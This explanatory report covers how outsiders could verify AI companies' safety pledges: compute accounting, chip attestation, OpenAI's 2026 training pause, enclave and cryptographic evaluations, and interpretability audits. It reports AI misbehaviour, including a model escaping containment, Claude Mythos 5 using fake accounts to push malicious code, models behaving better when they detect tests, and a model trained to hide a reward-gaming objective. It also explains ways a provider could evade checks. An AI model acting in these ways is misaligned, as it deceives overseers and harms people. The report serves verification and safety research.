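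The checker can then add up the jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of their peak. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they can perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

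If the declared jobs add up to 95% of this total, the missing 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. Running 5,000 of the chips on something else for the whole 90 days would use that much compute, as would running all 100,000 for four and a half days.

An honest company could easily have a gap of that size. Chips fail, jobs crash and restart, and engineers run tests that nobody logs. The capacity figure is also an estimate. If the chips really averaged 42% of their peak and the checker assumed 40%, the checker would miss the same 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP even though every declared job matched the estimate. Baker and colleagues' research list therefore includes better ways to predict how hard a given job should work a cluster and how much power it should draw.

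To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in this example, the checker would have to get the gap below 3.2%, or below 0.32% with a million chips. Raising the threshold helps for a while. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and an estimate that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, growth in compute would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months.

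A company could also hide the gap by overstating its declared jobs. The last step checks for this by re-running samples of the training. During training, the company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. It hands over hashes of all of them before it knows which ones the checker will choose. The checker then picks some stretches at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next on machines it trusts, and sees whether the result matches.

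If 5% of the stretches are false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one false stretch 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 will do so 95% of the time. When a run has 10,000 equal stretches, repeating 60 of them takes 0.6% of the original computing. Dividing the run into shorter stretches reduces the computing needed for the check, but the company has to store more checkpoints.

Even when a company is honest, re-running the same stretch of training can give slightly different results, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order. The checker therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest company could exploit. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Finally, the trusted machines would have to be set up at a site that both sides regard as secure.

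For a pledge like OpenAI's 20%, somebody would still have to decide which jobs count as safety work, because a chip's signature can't show that. A company could greatly reduce this problem by publishing the categories in advance and letting an auditor re-label a sample of jobs.

### Showing that a run did not happen

To show how much computing went into one model, a company needs good records only for the chips that trained it, but to show that it trained nothing, it needs records for every chip it could have used. A flawless log of 100,000 idle chips doesn't rule out a training run on another 10,000 elsewhere, which at the same rate would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A company also needs records for every chip it could have used to show that it kept a promise never to exceed a compute ceiling, or the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high.

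Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the known ones. Large centres are easier to find because a cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips draws about 100 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal from a grid operator, and its heat shows up in infrared images. But as Ansari points out, a power reading cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms for detecting training this way. Training is also hard to detect at an AI company because serving millions of customers keeps many chips busy around the clock.

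The other source of evidence is people, on whom three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by governments. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. If a secret run involved 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 87%. But their decisions are probably not independent, since colleagues who are loyal to the company or own a lot of its stock will tend to stay quiet together. Baker and colleagues therefore rate whistleblower programmes as ready to use but of unclear effectiveness.

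A company can also refuse to hand over its records. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is in violation. The voluntary AI pledges have no such rule, so a refusal gives outsiders reason to suspect a violation but does not establish one.

### Chips that keep the record

Much of this would be easier if the chips kept a trustworthy record of their own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could observe the work, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device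 would erase its keys, so it could no longer sign anything.

Processors in different machines could combine their records into one statement, such as that a model took less than a given amount of computing to train. The checker could confirm this without learning the exact amount or anything about the model's design. The owner could also configure the device to enforce a rule, such as refusing to run very large jobs without a licence. Petrie and colleagues propose making the whole design open source so that rivals could inspect it.

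FlexHEG's proponents are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Even a perfect device could show only that no training run above a threshold took place on a particular set of flexHEG chips. It would not cover older chips or chips without the enclosure.

Ansari compares the flexHEG with two alternatives. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop part of it from working. 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single barrier would protect them all. The other alternative uses performance counters that the H100 already has. It would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging. The flexHEG is easier to protect physically but has a single point of failure. Nobody has published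 how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Five of them help outsiders monitor compute.

| Method | What it can show | Feasibility in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Deployable now |
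| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if the company cooperates; near-term if it tries to evade |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Operation counters built into chips | How many FLOP a chip performed | Requires research and development |

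The classifying software has reached 95% accuracy in recognising training across ten kinds of AI model, but no one has systematically tested it on computers whose users were trying to fool it.

Baker and colleagues, writing nine months earlier, sound more pessimistic. They expected methods based on chips, or on devices attached to them, to remain open to circumvention until research had made substantial progress. They and Ansari largely agree that built-in counters are years of work away. They seem to differ over power readings, but Ansari's top rating is for detecting that a large cluster exists, whereas Baker and colleagues want readings precise enough to check the sum of all jobs, even against a state determined to cheat. A voluntary pledge probably needs something between the two standards, because an AI company is a weaker opponent than a state but is still rich and has excellent engineers.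 Ansari argues for hardware that reliably reveals tampering, since no hardware will keep everybody out.

Ansari drew the 2026 ratings from published work, not new tests of the technology, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. By the paper's estimate, chips with built-in metering would take 18 months to four years to design and another four years to spread widely enough. If the leading chip firms had begun in April 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034.

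Attestation has moved faster, because customers want it for their own security. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the security features on Nvidia's chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a system that extends those features across a rack of 72 chips. The 100,000 chips in the example would fill about 1,400 such racks, so a checker would still have to combine many statements into one account of a training run.

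Location checks are also close to ordinary use. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Because the owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, the check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away.

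The US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to require some form of location check on export-controlled chips. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for customers that uses communication delays to estimate where a chip is. Both were responses to smuggling. For a compute pledge, a location check would help to confirm that the declared chips are in the declared buildings and that none has been moved to a secret site. It would not reveal what the chips are computing or find undeclared chips.

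### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for its latest models "intended for deployment". OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. An outsider who detected training in those weeks could not have told from that alone whether the company was keeping its word.

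The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model in training got onto the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped that run, then decided to suspend all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, which it "defined broadly", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system again to look for others. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model that got out would not go back into training and that the company planned a new run in its place.

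OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the 11-day pause from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt development on Friday 25 September, and OpenAI's own incident report says the wider pause came after the company stopped the first run. OpenAI may have stopped everything on the 20th, with the public hearing five days later, or it may have stopped only one run that day and the rest afterwards. The published accounts leave both possibilities open, so it is unclear whether everything or only one run was stopped for nearly half of the 11 days.

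An outsider could have confirmed that OpenAI announced a pause and what the announcement covered. Confirming that the training stopped would have been harder. There was no public list of the "most capable models". Power readings would have been hard to interpret, since chips that stop training one model can serve customers or train a smaller one, and a grid operator could not tell the difference. A cloud provider would have known how many chips OpenAI was renting, but a customer with a long contract keeps its chips even when they are idle. Software that recognises AI training would have had to tell a forbidden model from a permitted one. Reinforcement learning would also have been hard for the software to recognise, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers.

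Attestation comes closest to what was needed. If OpenAI had given an outside checker signed records of every job, with hashes of the models involved, the checker could have searched those records for the paused models. No public record shows that anyone had such access. The methods in the literature also weren't designed for such a short halt. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of chips running for several months.

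Because the pause was short, a company could have gained little by cheating within a small gap in its account. In 11 days, the 100,000 chips of the earlier example could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 5% gap would leave only 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP unaccounted for. This does not prove that the company kept the pause, which allowed no training of those models at all.

There are reasons to believe OpenAI anyway. It made the incident public itself, and a false claim would have required everyone who worked on the paused models to stay silent. But OpenAI also had reasons to resume early. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic had argued in August that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. And only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the two conditions for ending the pause, which were repairing the gap and doing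 further testing.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system that holds much of the missing evidence. The system connects every "research inference workload", including the answers that models generate during training and evaluation, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. With a log from such a system for 20 September to 1 October, an outsider could answer most of their questions. The log would also have to include pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from stored text and generates nothing. OpenAI would control the log, so it would count as verification only if someone else could check it against the number of chips and the power they drew.

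Companies could already improve verification at little expense by sending an outside party a hash of each day's log during a pause. The hash would reveal nothing about the research, but an auditor who saw the log months later could tell whether anyone had altered it. An auditor may well be on site during the next pause. On 16 November, more than six weeks after the pause ended, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The announced assessments do not include counting chips.

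OpenAI has also suggested a rule that would be easier to check than a pause. On 28 September, while training was still on hold, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An auditor could check that the documentation exists and compare its dates with the start of each run. But the auditor would need a complete list of runs, and only a full account of the company's chips can show that the list is complete.

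## Evaluation pledges: showing that the right model was tested

A promise to test models before release usually takes up one sentence, but an outsider would have to check several claims to know whether the company kept it. Suppose a company announces that its new model refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons in a test on 3 March, and releases the model on 1 April. The announcement implies that:

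- the company ran a test;
- it ran the test on this model;
- it used the settings it stated, such as the number of attempts per question and the tools available to the model;
- the model refused 98% of the requests;
- the test came before the release;
- customers have been using the same model since 1 April.

The best-known case of a company reporting a score from a different model than the one it released did not involve safety. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement used those words, but LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena then added the downloadable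 version, which ranked 32nd.

The votes and the score were real, but they were for a different model from the one Meta released. LMArena could settle the matter within days because Meta had published Maverick's weights. If the model had been available only through Meta's own interface, LMArena could have tested the version offered that week, but it could not have known whether Meta changed the model later.

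Meta had also tried 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the launch, according to research by Singh and colleagues. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as an example of "benchmark hacking". Even if the 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

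### Fingerprinting the model

A company can commit to a specific model by publishing a hash of its weights before the test. Anyone who later obtains the weights can check them against the hash, which takes minutes for an open-weight model like Maverick. If the company also enters the hash and the test result in a public log that nobody can edit, the entry proves that both existed when it was made.

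A hash can show only whether two files are identical. Companies often compress a model before serving it by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which gives the file a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes compressing the model inside a secure enclave, which signs a statement linking the two hashes. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In the paper's prototype, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 58.9% of general-knowledge questions correctly at 16-bit precision and 51.4% in a 4-bit version, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

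The weights are also only part of what customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists cheaper substitutes that a provider could use without customers noticing. Some leave the weights unchanged, such as different hidden instructions, a lower limit on reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar question. Hidden instructions can affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request, so a useful record of a safety test would include hashes of the weights, the instructions, and any filters.

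### Running the test in an enclave

Customers of a closed model never receive a file they could hash, but an enclave can compute the hash for them and also run the test. In the procedure Schnabl and colleagues propose, the company and the auditor each check a signed hash of the enclave's software. The company then sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

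Since the test code contains the settings, the signed statement covers every claim in the example except that customers get the same model. To cover that claim, the company would also have to serve customers from enclaves. Each enclave would compare the weights it loads with the hash in the log and stop if they differed. Every answer would come with a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model and its score.

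The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. At the prices in the paper, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a factor of 48. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Nvidia's H100 has its own enclave mode, which slows it by less than 5%, according to a figure Trask and colleagues cite. For a model that fits on one such chip, computing cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

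Enclaves also let an evaluator keep the questions secret. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability, or the caution, that the test is meant to measure. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had seen test questions in training. Without an enclave, an evaluator testing a closed model must either send the company the questions in plain text through the model's ordinary interface or ask the company to hand over its weights, which it has good reason to refuse.

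In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested a way around this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how each organisation uploaded a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. After both organisations approved the code, the model and the questions went over encrypted channels to an enclave on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result and shut down.

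The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the test. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it did not protect any secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. The researcher could also see the model's whole design.

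Google went further in a pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The pilot used a real product, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and questions that were actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unused prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

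Each side in such a test may also want to hide some of its code, which makes it harder for the other side to know that the code won't copy secrets out of the enclave. OpenMined's software lets a party black out lines that use only approved operations that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Google's code for running Gemini used unapproved proprietary operations, and rewriting it would have been too much work. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead.

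AVERI also had to trust Google as the cloud provider. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google and plan to revisit it.

The pilot is better evidence that enclaves can keep information confidential than that they can verify a pledge. AVERI's staff graded the model's answers themselves, so the enclave's signature could not authenticate the grades, and the technical report contains no scores. The report also describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones used by Google's public interface. Flash-Lite ran on a single H100, but Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and would need clusters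 of enclaves.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A cryptographic proof can provide much of the same assurance without anyone having to trust a chipmaker. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It then accompanies an answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is called zero-knowledge. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to package such proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a dataset.

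These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that A times B equals C, and each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

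A(Br) = Cr.

This takes only 75 million multiplications (3 × 5,000²). If the checker works with remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, which is negligible for a prime around two billion. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks of this kind to cover a whole model, and the checker does not need the weights.

Proofs now cover much larger models than they did two years ago. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with *zkLLM*, a system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which also appeared in November 2026. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard episode.

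| System | Largest model in these results | Proving speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds per run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so FlashProve's lead is smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

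Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the answers to a test of 10,000 questions would cost $640 and take one graphics chip about 11 days. A company could easily afford that for a major release. Proving every answer that customers receive would be much harder, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Song reports that a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text.

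Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely, and a single 10,000-question test would produce more than half that many. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open-weight models.

FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each answer. By default, it checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next, which would be enough for a multiple-choice test. An optional check for longer answers uses a looser standard and accepts a reply that has been cut short as complete. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a company could exploit this by cutting off an answer just before the harmful part.

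Sable and FlashProve also prove statements about a modified model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the order of the additions. Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, its scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A company would have to either serve the whole-number version to its customers or show separately that the difference does not matter for the risk in question.

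Song's design avoids this problem by checking random samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. As with re-run stretches of a training run, more samples make a fake harder to hide. With 105 samples, a provider that fakes half of the work has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping detection, even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. But at these default settings, a provider that fakes slightly less than half can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples in each of three groups, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times the resources. The method has had only small trials so far. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

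### Checking an interface from outside

Without signed statements or proofs, an outsider can still compare an interface's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats this as a standard statistical problem, starting from the assumption that both sets of answers come from the same model. For each prompt, the auditor can collect, say, 99 answers from the reference copy, score them, and see where the interface's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks suggest a different model.

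A dishonest provider can make model swaps much harder to detect by swapping on only some requests. If it swaps on 10% of them, the average difference between the two sets of answers shrinks to a tenth, and an auditor who relies on averages needs about a hundred times as many requests to detect it. A test that needs 100 requests to catch a complete swap would need about 10,000. The provider might also recognise the auditor's prompts and answer those with the real model, so the prompts have to look like ordinary traffic.

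Honest providers may run the same model with different software, precision and hidden instructions, and an auditor who compares them all with one reference copy may mistake these differences for a swapped model. To limit such errors, *API-TAIL* (2026) accepts a test only if it flags each honest provider in the evaluation at most 10% of the time, and if that result holds in at least 16 of 20 repeats with fresh calibration data. Even at this standard, a survey of 20 honest providers could wrongly flag two of them.

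With the provider's help, the comparison can be far more precise. In *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, the provider records a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The method caught every change of model, prompt or precision in its developers' tests and raised no false alarms, but the checker needs a copy of the weights to recompute the fingerprint. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several purely statistical methods against providers that compress models, swap them at random or evade known tests. It concluded by suggesting enclaves as a possible route to provable results.

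These methods do little for pledges about closed models, mainly because they need a reference copy and only the developer has one. An evaluator who tested the model before release could partly work around this by keeping its answers and later sending the same prompts to the public interface. A mismatch would give the evaluator a specific difference to ask the company about. It would not prove that the company had swapped the model, because the company might have added a filter or new instructions instead.

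### What a correct test can miss

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verifying a test into three problems: evaluating the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. Hashes, enclaves and proofs help with the first two. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is still early, so many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify even if the technical problems are solved.

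A test's result can depend heavily on its design, including the number of attempts per question. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question 3% of the time. A test with one attempt per question would show a success rate of about 3%, and an enclave's signed record of that result would be accurate. But a user who asks 50 times has a 78% chance of getting at least one usable answer. Other choices affect the result too, such as whether the testers give the model tools or train it to stop refusing. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

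Signed settings let readers see that the company allowed only one attempt. Readers cannot judge the questions as easily, because the questions have to stay secret to prevent companies from training on them. Schnabl and colleagues' procedure partly addresses this by having the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the code before the test. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement of the test, but would no longer have to take the company's word for the result.

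Somebody also has to decide what score is good enough. Baker and colleagues point out that reliably checking that a model scores below some limit on a risk test doesn't settle whether staying below that limit addresses the risk. Even if the company in the opening example could prove its 98% refusal rate, a reader would still need to know how much harm the other 2% of answers could do.

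## Claims about a model's goals: what tests and interpretability can confirm

Some pledges concern what a model is like, whereas a refusal rate describes what it did in a test. Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to monitor whether their models behave as intended. Developers also tell the public that a model is aligned (that it pursues the goals they meant it to have), does not deceive users, or lacks some dangerous tendency. These claims cover every situation the model will encounter, including those nobody has tested.

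Suppose two models each give honest answers in 10,000 test conversations. One is always honest, while the other is honest whenever a check seems likely but otherwise misleads users if that serves its goal. Their test records are identical, so nobody can use them to tell the models apart.

Even for a model that hides nothing, if testers find no misleading answers in 10,000 conversations, a standard statistical rule lets them conclude with 95% confidence only that the model misleads users in fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 misleading ones. The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use, which is false if the model can tell the two apart.

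### Test awareness

Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of all tests and misbehaves at a rate m the rest of the time, the testers will measure a rate of

(1 − a)m.

A model that misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises, would misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. In 10,000 tests, the testers would see 50 failures instead of 500.

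Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure can't replace the 90% in the example, because a model may consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave as it would have anyway.

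Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect of test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal activity links test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

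A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the instructions began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no extra line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
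|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks 46 percentage points better than the older one when an extra line tells the model about the test, but only 23 points better without that line. So half of the apparent progress depended on the line. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task with an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

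Even specialists with extensive access to AI models disagree about what test results show. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later checks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

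Test awareness can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that is wrong about being in a test can do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

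### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, researchers may be able to detect this from its activations even when they can't tell from its answer.

The simplest tool is a **probe**. To build one for deception, researchers record the model's activations for answers they know to be honest or deceptive. They then fit a formula that weights each activation so that the weighted total is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. They can then apply the formula to new answers.

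In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception from the internal activations of an open-weight Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. A probe can learn only from deception that researchers have already labelled, and most of those examples come from situations the researchers set up themselves. A model that deceives for other reasons may produce a different pattern of activations. In a service with ten million chats a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would also produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

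Researchers can build a **feature dictionary** without labels in advance. They train a second, simpler network to rebuild each list of activations by adding a few entries from a very large dictionary. They then name an entry, such as "refusal", based on the texts in which it is active. They test the name by turning the entry up or down inside the model and watching what changes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used dictionary features to study a model that was withholding correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, it answered only 62 (48.1%) correctly. They traced the drop to a single refusal feature, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Turning that feature down raised accuracy to 93%. This intervention shows that the feature caused most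 of the errors, whereas a probe could have shown only that it was active when the model answered wrongly.

The dictionary is still an approximation, because the activations rebuilt from it never match the originals exactly. Researchers can also misname an entry. The dictionary may have no entry for the trait they are looking for, so failing to find a "deception" feature is weak evidence that the model is honest.

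A third group of tools **translates activations into text**. For Anthropic's Jacobian lens, researchers measure how small changes in one layer's activations would change the words the model goes on to produce, then average these measurements over many pieces of text. They use the average to convert activations into words, which shows what concepts the model is working with before it writes anything. Some of the measurements are very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in a later *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. Their version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

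In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. An auditor could ask such a tool whether the other model's activations represent its situation as a test. The answers are easy to read but hard to check, because the tool may fill gaps with plausible guesses.

Researchers can also use these tools to estimate how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that appeared when the model recognised a test. When Anthropic suppressed them and ran its tests again, the model misbehaved somewhat more. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's interpretability work, names the study as an influence on the team's thinking. An experiment like this gives the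 direction and rough size of the effect, which cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2. But suppressing activations may also disturb other parts of the model, so some of the change may be unrelated to test awareness.

### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows for certain what goals a commercial model has, so it is hard to tell whether an audit of one has reached the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it.

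Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to admit it. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

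Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used feature dictionaries, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer can, and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that a hidden objective can leave traces that people can find. It is weaker evidence about interpretability alone. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. A single team might also have failed for other reasons. The planted objective also came with documents that explained it. If a company's model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data would probably not explain it.

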